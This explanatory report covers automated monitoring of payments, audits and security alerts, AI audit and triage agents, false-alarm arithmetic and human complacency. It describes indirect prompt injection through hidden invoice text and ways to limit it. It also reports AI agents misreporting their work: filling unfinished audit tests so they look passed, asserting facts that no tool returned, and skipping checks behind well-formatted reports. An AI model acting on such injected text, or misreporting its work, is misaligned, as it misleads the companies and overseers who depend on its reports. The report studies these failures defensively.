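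The strongest recent evidence on audit work comes from *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers created six fictional companies, with an average of 179 files each, and asked eleven models to complete 45 workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors document their tests and conclusions. Each workpaper specified the procedures to follow, and licensed auditors designed the grading. Each model attempted every workpaper eight times. Several of the researchers work or have worked at Modus, an audit company.

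The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met 95.8% of the individual grading criteria but got everything right in only 69% of attempts. It passed all eight attempts on 44% of the workpapers. With a 69% pass rate, that figure would have been only about 5% if every workpaper had been equally hard and each attempt independent, so the model was much more reliable on some workpapers than on others. On the workpapers it didn't always pass, it succeeded in about 45% of attempts. Running an agent several times and comparing the answers should therefore reveal some of its weak spots, but not the errors it makes every time.

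The auditors who reviewed the work found four recurring faults:

- Agents changed a figure without following its effect on the rest of the workpaper.
- They searched the most obvious document and concluded that the information did not exist, when it was in another file.
- They accepted the client's own report as proof when a bank statement was available.
- When the evidence for a test was missing, they filled in the workpaper with whatever they had instead of leaving the test open.

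Three of these could give false assurance when there is a real problem. The last is particularly serious for a monitor, because it makes an unfinished test look the same as a passed one.

Reviewing the work helped but did not catch every error. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review and correct workpapers, the share that passed rose from 29% to 62%, but other reviews made individual workpapers worse. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives a reason not to count such a review as an independent check. It describes a hypothetical internal audit team that uses a second agent to repeat the work of an invoice-matching agent. If both agents use the same family of models and the same data connections, the paper gives the arrangement its lowest grade for independence, the same grade as an agent that checks itself.

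Scores on APEX-Accounting were far lower. The test has 160 tasks, including reconciliations and explanations of differences from budget. Nine models each attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5 met the most grading criteria, 56.4%, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly, so these figures don't measure performance on ordinary bookkeeping. Part of the gap may also be due to the instructions, since APEX-Accounting left the method to the agent, while the workpapers in the other test spelled it out.

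Among 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models, most failed because of faulty reasoning about the right documents, and none failed mainly because of a tool error. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 of restricted money. The report was real, so a reviewer would have to check whether it gave the donor's permission.

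Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. AuditFraudBench tests models on real company filings and enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its tasks include judging whether managers gave the true reason for a change in profit and whether a passage misleads readers without stating anything false. Liu and colleagues found that models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families struggled to combine the figures, the wording and the evidence of misconduct.

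AI agents that investigate problems in computer operations typically take in logs from several systems, recent alerts and sometimes a record of recent changes, then produce a likely cause with supporting evidence, according to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of the field. Meta uses one such agent, Diviner, for several thousand investigations a month. Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta scored and pointed staff in a useful direction in 60%. Half of its completed investigations took about 15 minutes or less. Staff resolved incidents about 52% faster with its help, although Meta compared groups of incidents and did not assign the agent at random. An agent that is often wrong about the cause can evidently still save time when engineers check its ideas and make the repairs themselves. The same accuracy would be much more dangerous if a company closed cases without checking the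 agent's conclusions.

### False alarms and model updates

A model that looks for errors may find them everywhere. Panda also gave a sample of the company accounts to AI models, with instructions to work through a list of common accounting relationships. The sample had 62 sets with a planted error and 43 clean ones. These are some of the results:

| Checker | Planted errors caught | Clean accounts flagged |
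|---|---|---|
| 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts. Their arithmetic was usually right. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added up cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because the accounts gave total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference was other assets that the simplified accounts didn't list. The instructions probably encouraged this mistake by presenting the relationships as if the listed items were complete. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also overstates its ability, because some planted errors had left stray decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded them off, the model caught 79.0%.

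The two Claude Sonnet rows show how much an update could change a monitor. A company that moved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 with the same instructions would have gone from flagging none of the clean accounts to flagging all of them. Panda compared the two versions on a single task and did not follow an agent over time, so the comparison can't show how often updates cause such changes. But a company can avoid the worst of them by fixing the model version, testing any new version on past cases with known answers, and keeping the old one in service until the new one passes. The test needs to include clean cases, because both versions would have scored 100% on faulty accounts alone.

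### Invented evidence and hidden instructions

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even when a tool clearly reports that it has failed. Ghosh and colleagues warn that general-purpose agents may treat a failed query as proof that a problem is absent, or confidently report facts that no tool returned. Diviner therefore records the status of each query and requires every claim to cite evidence that staff can retrieve. Even so, it scored 80% on average for how well evidence supported its claims.

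Software can check some of this. *EAIR* (2026) tested agents that audit the recorded work of other agents. A finding passed the test for traceable evidence only if every item pointed to a real step in the record and quoted it word for word. In one set of 87 findings, which quoted the record 10.7 times each on average, only 42 passed. But this test doesn't show whether an agent investigated thoroughly enough. Grok 4.20 Reasoning returned 97 of 100 reports in the correct format but gave a verdict on risk for only 18 of the 44 records with planted problems. The log of its tool calls showed which investigations it had skipped. A correctly formatted report doesn't prove that the agent carried out every check, so a company should keep the log and compare it with the procedure.

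People who write the documents an AI agent reads can also use them to mislead it. A dishonest supplier could add a sentence to an invoice, perhaps in text too small for a person to notice, telling any AI system that a manager has already approved the payment. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the documents as text and may not distinguish between them. A fixed rule that reads only the quantity on the invoice is not vulnerable to this.

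Companies can label document text as untrusted, strip out hidden text, and train or instruct the model to ignore commands inside documents, but a new wording may still get through. Limiting what a deceived agent can do is safer. An agent that investigates invoices needs to read records, but not to release payments or change a supplier's bank details. Zhu and Cai note that narrow, structured tools make this easier, since the receiving system can check who is making each request, reject invalid requests and keep a record. The company can also look up approvals in its approval system and never accept them from the invoice. The false sentence might then still make the agent's report wrong, but it couldn't cause the money to be released.

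### When to use a rule and when to use an agent

A fixed rule suits any check that someone can state exactly and run on reliable, structured data. Examples include matching quantities, finding duplicate invoices, comparing totals and enforcing approval limits. An agent could do these checks, but it would cost more and might give different answers when run twice on the same data. Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $3.30 and took 11 minutes per workpaper in FinancialAuditBench. Checking an invoice is a smaller job, but even at a tenth of that price, checking 1,000 invoices a night would cost about $120,000 a year.

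An agent is more useful when the evidence is in contracts and emails, or when each finding changes what to look for next. Ghosh and colleagues make a similar distinction for computer faults. Written procedures and automated checks work well for failures a team has anticipated, but they can't adapt the search when the evidence rules out the expected cause. Agents can also save a lot of time on this kind of work. They took a median of seven to twelve minutes to produce the workpapers, compared with an estimated two to twelve hours for an auditor, although neither figure includes a senior auditor's review.

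For payments, the pump manufacturer could run its rules on every invoice, use a statistical model to watch the totals, and send an agent only the cases that either one flags. This keeps the cost down and gives the agent a specific question to answer, but the agent never sees an invoice that passed the rules and was too small to noticeably change the totals. When the agent's investigations keep turning up the same trick, such as full bills for short deliveries, the company can write a rule to catch it. Meta does something similar with Diviner, turning lessons from past incidents into reusable checks. The staff responsible for each system must approve these checks before the agent can use them.

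## Turning detections into alerts people can handle

Statistical models and many AI models give each record a score, and the company chooses a threshold, the score at which a record becomes an alert. If the pump manufacturer lowers the threshold, the monitor catches more bad payments but also gives clerks more false alarms. Fixed rules involve the same trade-off, since a match that tolerates a 2% difference in quantity flags more invoices than one that tolerates 5%.

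### Why rare problems produce mostly false alarms

Precision depends on the base rate, the monitor's detection rate (the share of real problems it flags), and its false-alarm rate (the share of clean records it flags).

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose a large company makes 1,000,000 payments a year and 1,000 of them are wrong. Its monitor catches 90% of the wrong payments and flags 2% of the correct ones. A second monitor also catches 90% of the wrong payments but flags only 0.1% of the correct ones.

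| | 2% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 900 | 900 |
| False alerts | 19,980 | 999 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 47% |
| Review time at ten minutes an alert | 3,480 hours | 317 hours |
| Problems missed | 100 | 100 |

Most of the first monitor's alerts are false because its 2% false-alarm rate applies to 999,000 clean payments, while its 90% detection rate applies to only 1,000 wrong ones. A better detection rate would barely help, since catching every wrong payment would raise precision to only 4.8%. Raising the alert threshold wouldn't be enough to match the second monitor either, because the first would lose some of its 900 true alerts.

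Published figures on false alarms are hard to compare, partly because "false-positive rate" has two meanings. Statisticians use it for the share of clean records that a monitor flags, which is 2% for the first monitor. Banks and security teams often use it for the share of alerts that turn out to be false, which is 95.7% for the same monitor.

*FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (The Paypers, 2026) cites a 2023 Datos Insights estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts in banks' money-laundering checks are false. Shield, which sells compliance software, cites a 2026 survey in which the average financial institution had about a million first-level alerts a year, and fewer than 0.02% of them, or fewer than 200, went beyond initial review.

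Estimates for computer security vary more. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research that found rates near 99% and industry reports that put them at 40% to 45%. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that many security alerts correctly match a suspicious pattern that has an innocent cause. Teams may differ on whether they count these as false alarms.

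### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose a clerk's ten-minute review costs $10, and a wrong payment loses $2,000 if nobody catches it. If a payment has a probability p of being wrong, letting it through costs $2,000 × p on average, while an alert costs $10 whatever the clerk finds. An alert is therefore worthwhile when p is above 10 ÷ 2,000, or 0.5%. The general rule is:

alert when p > F ÷ (F + M)

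F is the cost of a false alarm, and M is the extra cost of missing a problem instead of catching it. M is $1,990 here because catching the problem also requires a $10 review. The calculation assumes that the clerk always recognises wrong payments and can stop them. If the clerk recognises only half of them, a review is worth half as much and the threshold should double to 1%.

At a threshold of 0.5%, 199 out of 200 borderline alerts are false, yet reviewing them still prevents enough losses to cover its cost. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong. The first monitor's alerts take 3,480 hours to review, at a cost of about $209,000, and the reviews prevent $1.8 million in losses, provided that clerks keep checking carefully even though 96% of alerts are false.

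The threshold should also depend on the amount at stake. For a $200,000 payment, the same arithmetic justifies a review at a probability of 0.005%. But p has to be a real probability, meaning that about 5% of the payments the model scores at 5% are wrong. Many models' scores only rank records, so the company has to compare them with past outcomes before using them in the formula.

Some misses, such as failing to detect a hacker who stays in the network for months, have no obvious price. In these cases, a company can set a maximum miss rate and choose the threshold that produces the fewest alerts within that limit. The security company Sophos sets its threshold this way (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025, *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*). On past data, its system could remove 34% of alerts from analysts' queues with a miss rate of 1.5%.

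All of this assumes the company has enough staff. If the million payments came in a month instead of a year, 3,480 hours of review would keep more than 20 clerks busy full time. A company with five clerks would do better to multiply each payment's probability of being wrong by its value, and have the clerks review the payments with the largest expected loss first.

### Alarm floods

An alarm flood occurs when more alerts arrive than people can handle. In *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*, Alles, Brennan and colleagues (2018, first published 2006) describe a pilot in Siemens' US internal IT audit department that used a separate monitor with read-only access to the company's main business system. The team found that they could turn far more of an audit into formal rules than people had thought. This made automation easier, but every new rule can also raise alarms, and the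 team identified preventing alarm floods as a critical task. Jans and Hosseinpour (2018), in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, write that these floods can incapacitate an internal audit department.

The Siemens team arranged its alarms in a hierarchy and sent each one to people according to their roles. The Bell Laboratories team had similarly wanted separate levels for faults, managers and auditors. Suppose the pump manufacturer's price list fails to load, so all 400 invoices from the North plant disagree with their orders. With a hierarchy, the monitor can group these exceptions under one alarm about the price list and send it to the IT staff. An ordinary overpayment goes to an accounts clerk, and an order whose buyer also approved it goes to internal audit. Grouping can hide a real overcharge on one of the 400 invoices, so the monitor has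 to check them all again once the price list loads.

Factories and power plants have dealt with alarm floods for longer, and their industry publishes limits on alarm rates. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering says about one alarm every ten minutes, or 150 a day, is likely to be acceptable, because an operator can respond without neglecting other work. It calls two every ten minutes, or about 300 a day, the "maximum manageable". Emerson, which makes industrial control systems, cites a similar published maximum of 12 an hour but adds that these targets need more research on how operators perform.

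Averages can also hide a flood of alarms. A plant with 150 alarms a day meets the first limit even if all 150 arrive in the same hour. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) attributes floods during plant upsets to poor prioritisation and to alarms that don't adjust to the plant's operating state. For example, a low-flow alarm that is useful while a pump should be running becomes a nuisance when someone has switched the pump off for maintenance.

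These limits don't transfer directly to payments, because a clerk may have days to respond to an alert, while an operator may have minutes. But a company can make the same kind of calculation. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, a clerk who does nothing else can review 48 in an eight-hour day.

Many security teams receive far more than that. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 security alerts a day and seven people to handle them, who investigated 37%. If all seven spent eight hours a day on nothing else, each alert they investigated would get about two minutes of one person's time. The survey's sponsor sells AI software for security teams.

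### Combining several signals

A new supplier bank account, an invoice just under the approval limit and a payment request on a Sunday may each be harmless, but an invoice with all three deserves a look. Combining signals can raise precision, although the effect on the number of problems missed depends on how the company combines them.

Suppose the large company runs two monitors with independent errors, each of which catches 90% of wrong payments and flags 2% of clean ones.

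| | Alert only if both flag it | Alert if either flags it |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 810 | 990 |
| False alerts | about 400 | about 39,560 |
| Precision | 67% | 2.4% |
| Problems missed | 190 | 10 |

Real monitors seldom make independent errors. A month-end rush of invoices might set off both monitors, so requiring them to agree would remove fewer false alarms than the table shows.

Auditing researchers have proposed more flexible combinations, which Jans and Hosseinpour summarise. In 2012, Perols and Murthy suggested gathering information about each exception from several sources and using machine learning to classify the exception. In 2016, Li and other researchers proposed giving each exception a suspicion score based on the rules it broke. They used belief functions, which are related to probability but can leave part of the judgement undecided when the evidence is weak. Auditors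 investigate the highest-scoring exceptions first and label each one normal, erroneous or fraudulent, and the system uses these labels to adjust its confidence level for each rule. Jans and Hosseinpour propose a classifier that can also refer undecided transactions to an auditor. They warn against simply sampling the exceptions, because that gives up much of the benefit of testing every transaction.

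Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) have since tested a simple version of this idea on actual security alerts in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They ranked alerts by five signals: the rule's severity, how many alerts were close together on the same machine or account, how many different kinds there were, how rare each kind was, and whether they came at irregular times. Their main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which is 50% for a random order. Across eight datasets, it averaged 92% for the combined signals, 87% for the best single signal and 72% for severity alone. The method needs no training data and very little computing power, so a company could try it before paying for an AI agent.

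Different methods may also find different problems. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, compared three ways of choosing which alerts to escalate, using 74,909 alerts that analysts had labelled. The methods prioritized largely different alerts, so a team that reviews only the top of one method's list could miss problems that another method ranks highly.

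### Letting software close alerts

Ranking only changes the order in which people see alerts, but some companies now use AI agents to investigate alerts and close the harmless ones, so that people never see them. Starling Bank in the UK has an agent that decides money-laundering alerts within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). The bank has not published how much of this work people review. The Paypers reports that an agent from the banking technology company FIS uses Anthropic's Claude models to gather evidence and recommend a decision, but an analyst must confirm every closure. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the FIS agent, projects that it will cut initial review time by more than 90%.

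If an agent wrongly closes a true alert, a problem that the monitor detected is missed anyway. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 900 of the 1,000 wrong payments. If the agent wrongly closes 5% of those alerts, another 45 wrong payments go through, and total misses rise from 100 to 145. The overall detection rate is the monitor's rate multiplied by the share of true alerts that the agent keeps open, or 90% × 95% = 85.5%.

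The largest live measurement comes from Sophos, whose system is a trained classifier, not an AI agent. It predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, mostly from what analysts did with similar alerts. Turcotte and colleagues report that it processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them. They sent analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed and estimated a miss rate of 1.36%. For all but two of the misses, the same security event also set off other alerts that the system handled correctly. Turcotte and colleagues took the analysts' decisions as correct, so an attack that the analysts would also have dismissed doesn't count as a miss.

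AI agents did much worse in a controlled test. Tsegai and colleagues gave five common agent designs 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from a simulated attack. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. One design dismissed 98.6% of them when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. When one design was asked to review its own decisions, it corrected 16 errors but introduced 79 new ones.

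The researchers then divided the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, the second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the third decides. The third agent can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or if the search was thorough enough to justify closing it. This system dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. In a smaller sample, the same system caught between 9% and 100% of the attacks, depending on which of five openly available models it used.

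That study didn't cover payments, but its results can show how to weigh the costs. If the redesigned system performed equally well on the first monitor's 20,880 alerts, it would send about 1,100 of them to clerks and save roughly 3,300 hours, worth about $198,000. It would also wrongly close about 28 true alerts, costing $56,000 at $2,000 each. After about $2,300 in model fees, the company would save money overall unless the average miss cost more than about $7,000. The best of the five original designs would wrongly close about 364 true alerts and lose $728,000, far more than it could save.

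Newer models may do better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised 48 of 50 real attacks in one set of alerts and four of five in another, with no false alarms in either. These sets are too small to show how often it would close an alert about a real attack in daily use.

An agent that does well on past alerts may also do worse on later ones. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) took real past alerts of four types from a large company and, for each type, refined an agent's written instructions until it missed no threats. On later alerts, the agent again caught every threat of three types but only 80.7% of the fourth. For one of the three, it did so partly by sending many more harmless alerts to people, which lowered its accuracy from 90.7% to 53.7%.

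Agents that act on their verdicts can respond faster but may stop fewer attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated responses to 73 attack cases. When people reviewed every alert, they did 76 reviews a day and contained 32 cases, in a median of 28.7 minutes. In another setup, a model closed the alerts it judged benign and immediately isolated the users or machines it was confident were malicious. People then did only six reviews a day, and the median containment time fell to 8.9 minutes. But this setup contained only 17 cases, and two of the model's 16 daily actions were against harmless activity.

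Companies often measure an agent by how many of its closures are correct or how often it agrees with analysts. Like overall accuracy, both figures can look good when real problems are rare. The best of the five original designs was right in about 92% of its closures but dismissed 40.4% of the attacks. The software company Elastic reports that its security agents now agree with analysts 92% of the time, up from 60% before it gave them more context, including how analysts had closed similar cases. That rate doesn't measure how many real threats the agents dismissed.

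A wrong closure can also cause later misses if the company uses closed alerts to adjust the monitor. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) warns that this kind of feedback can create blind spots, including ones that attackers control. If an agent repeatedly closes alerts because a dishonest supplier promises that the missing pumps are on their way, the monitor may learn that this supplier's mismatches are harmless and stop raising alerts about them. When Sophos trains the next version of its system, it leaves out the alerts that the system closed. The pump manufacturer could do the same, and let the agent close a mismatch only when the warehouse has recorded the arrival of the missing pumps.

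## Why people stop checking a monitor that is usually right

When a monitor raises an alert, clerks decide whether to act on it. When it doesn't, they decide whether to release the payments or check for themselves. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) calls acting on an alert "compliance" and not intervening when there is none "reliance". Because "reliance" usually covers both, "acting on alerts" and "relying on silence" are clearer names.

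It is often sensible to assume that no alerts means no problems, but this becomes complacency when people check a monitor less than its actual failure rate warrants. A clerk who hasn't opened the delivery log for a year, for example, may be complacent. Automation bias is following a system's output, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking other available evidence. A clerk shows automation bias by paying for 100 pumps because no alert came, even though the delivery record on the desk shows 90.

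### What false alarms and misses do to trust

In principle, how readily clerks act on alerts should depend on how often alerts are right, and how much they rely on silence should depend on how often silence is right. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments, precision was 20%, and 99.9% of the payments without an alert were correct. If a badly written rule adds 1,000 false alarms, precision falls to 3%, but 99.9% of the payments without an alert are still correct. The clerks then have good reason to doubt alerts but no new reason to doubt silence. If the monitor instead misses more errors, the clerks mainly have reason to check the payments without an alert more carefully.

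*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. In the experiment, 32 students steered a target with a joystick while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. They had to do some mental arithmetic to spot these failures, which occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the other three each had an aid, a computer voice that announced failures. One aid was perfect, another raised 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and the third missed 32 of the 40 failures but raised no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and a green or red flash after each trial showed whether they had answered correctly.

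As expected, students with the miss-prone aid still believed its alerts but kept watching the gauge. They responded to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds), and caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, but watching the gauge made them steer worse. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, because they double-checked the gauge before pressing the key.

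The false alarms also hurt performance in a way the simple theory doesn't predict. The aid that raised them never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. But they steered worse during the silences than students with the perfect aid, and they reacted more slowly and detected failures less accurately than students with no aid.

Other experiments also found that the effects of false alarms and misses overlap. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of pilots flying simulated drones with aids that were right 60% of the time. Frequent false alarms made the pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, which in theory only misses should do. In 2009 Rice studied people searching aerial photographs for weapons. Both kinds of error made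 them less willing to act on an alert and less willing to rely on the absence of one, but false alarms mainly had the first effect and misses the second.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable. People who are repeatedly interrupted for nothing may conclude that the whole system is unreliable, without working out which kind of error it makes. The interruptions may also break their concentration. The students responded more slowly, which counts against a third explanation, that they looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, because that should have made them faster.

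These results need a large correction when applied to a company, because the students learned about every miss within 30 seconds. Misses make people rely less on a monitor's silence only if people hear about them. A false alarm takes an accounts clerk ten minutes and is hard to forget, but nobody may ever find out that the monitor missed a $2,000 overpayment to a supplier.

### Watching for rare failures

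The best-known experiment on complacency tested how well people catch a monitor's misses while busy with something else. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues first reported it in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the fuller and more widely cited version in 1993. In the 1992 report, 24 adults worked on a flight simulation for twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each block had 16 faults. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had up to ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

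For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or nine of 16. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block. Participants in the alternating group soon caught more than 80% of the faults the computer missed. Those in the constant group caught far fewer, and this was equally true whether the computer missed two faults per block or seven. When the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the alternating group.

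The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of something when they first meet it and stop revising that view if the thing keeps behaving the same way. A monitor that caught nine out of 16 faults was poor, but its performance was constant, and people got used to it. A nightly invoice match is similarly constant. The finding helps explain the problem but offers little help in solving it, because nobody would make a monitor less consistent just to keep staff alert.

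The study may make its participants look worse than they were, for two reasons. Before the main trials, the researchers told them to focus on steering and fuel, although they also asked them to supervise the computer. And in the second experiment of the 1993 paper, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied, so people were able to detect the failures but did it badly when they had other work.

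Real monitors are also far more reliable than 14 out of 16. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. To imitate a system that almost never fails, they tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. People also did worse as they gained experience with the system and when displays took more thought to read. All of these conditions apply to an accounts clerk who has used the same match for years and would have to compare three documents to check it.

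The participants' trust rose with reliability while their monitoring declined. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation on which the paper builds, also found that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored worse overall. This doesn't prove that trust caused the poor monitoring, since a reliable system gives people both a reason to trust it and fewer failures to practise on. A test with a single failure is statistically weak, because each person either notices it or doesn't, but it's closer to the work of an accounts department than a test with 16 faults every ten minutes.

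### Competing tasks

Laziness is a poor explanation for missed failures if people can catch them when they have nothing else to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and explains the misses mainly by attention. People with several tasks have to divide their attention, and the automated task seems to need it least. A pilot who looks away from the steering will go off course within seconds, but the gauges are almost always fine without the pilot's attention. Each glance at the gauges that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile. On this account, complacency and automation bias overlap. In complacency, people don't look at the evidence, and in automation bias, they may look at it but give it too little weight against the system's output.

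The review found both problems in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure complacency. Having a senior accountant oversee the monitor may therefore not solve the problem. The accountant may be better at judging a suspicious invoice, but also has more other work to do.

Aviation records fit the attention account. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes Jones and Endsley's 1996 analysis of 143 incidents reported to an American aviation safety database. The largest group of errors came from failing to monitor available information, most often because another task had distracted the crew. The crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in December 1972 was distracted in this way. They were busy with a landing-gear light that had not come on, and nobody noticed in time that the autopilot was no longer holding the plane's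 altitude.

Personality may play a part. Gawron also describes a 2001 study by Prinzel and other researchers, in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation and then did a similar set of flight tasks. Those who scored high on "complacency potential" did worse at monitoring, but they also did worse at steering by hand, so the questionnaire may have measured something broader, such as motivation or general ability.

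### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a person who looks carefully may no longer recognize a problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories, power plants and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the ones they can't automate. Without the easy cases, operators get less practice and their skills decline. Yet they have to step in only when something unusual is wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

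Before the pump manufacturer had a nightly match, its clerks compared every invoice with its delivery record. They learned which warehouse entered deliveries late and which supplier rounded quantities up. Now they see only the mismatches that the software can't explain. If an AI agent investigates those as well, the clerks will see only the disputes it can't resolve, and will have to judge them without having handled an ordinary one for months. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

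Operators also lose track of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has had no such preparation. This problem applies fully to a security analyst who has to stop an attack within minutes, but less to a clerk who has three days to pay a disputed invoice and can read the file first.

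Bainbridge cited laboratory studies from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults, then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Twenty years later, operators at FirstEnergy didn't notice for more than an hour that their alarm had stopped working. Bainbridge was also sceptical of making people keep a log, because they can copy down numbers without taking them in. A clerk who initials "no exceptions" every morning may likewise never look at how many invoices the match checked.

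A deeper problem is that people are asked to supervise a system the company installed because it does the job better than they do. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify its decisions as they happen. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called supervising such a system "an impossible task". She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees a trend until it is out of control. Similarly, an AI agent that corrects a supplier's wrong prices every night without reporting it could leave the purchasing manager unaware that the supplier's price list is out of date.

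Bainbridge's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and some of the ironies she describes depend on how a company divides work between people and the monitor. Clerks who still match a few ordinary invoices by hand each week, for example, lose less skill. But as the monitor improves, its users still get less practice and find fewer errors when they check.

### When less checking makes sense

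A missed problem doesn't prove that somebody should have been checking. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, write of "apparent over-reliance on automation", and the qualification is important. Checks take time that people could spend on other work. If q is the chance that an unseen failure is present, L is the loss that a check would prevent by finding it, and C is the cost of the check, then checking pays when:

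q × L > C

In the earlier example, the large company's first monitor flags 20,880 of a million payments a year and misses 100 wrong ones. Each of the 979,120 payments that raise no alert has about a 0.01% chance of being wrong. With $2,000 at stake, the expected loss on each is 20 cents, while a check costs $10. Checking them all would cost $9.8 million to save $200,000. A clerk is therefore right not to check ordinary payments without alerts, even though 100 wrong ones go out every year. At the same miss rate, a check is worthwhile only for payments above about $98,000, if the company would lose the whole amount.

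Checking that the monitor itself still works is a much better bargain. The company makes about 4,000 payments per working day, and the monitor's alerts normally save about $7,200 of losses. Suppose someone can confirm in five minutes, at a cost of $5, that all the day's records reached it. If the person does this every T working days, a failure will run for T ÷ 2 days on average before anyone finds it. With a daily failure chance f and a daily loss D during a failure, the checks cost C ÷ T per day and the undetected failures cost f × D × T ÷ 2. The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives:

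T = √(2C ÷ (f × D))

For a monitor that fails once in 500 working days, or about every two years, T is 0.8, so the company should check daily. For one that fails once in 50,000 days, T is about eight. People are right to check a more reliable monitor less often, but it would be complacent to stop altogether, because T grows only with the square root of the time between failures. A monitor that is 100 times as reliable should still be checked a tenth as often.

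This reasoning also casts doubt on the laboratory evidence. Researchers can't say that participants looked too seldom without working out how often participants should look. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) did so in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, which modelled the efficiency of each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and applied the model to results from earlier experiments. The best strategy for that task was the same however reliable the automation was. People using automation with constant, high reliability used a less efficient strategy than the best one, but their strategy became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

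So the participants paid imperfect attention, but "complacency" may be the wrong word for that. The result doesn't contradict the square-root formula, which assumes that a failure continues until someone finds it. Faults in flight simulations may last only seconds, so the best times to look can be quite different from those the formula gives.

### When the estimate is wrong

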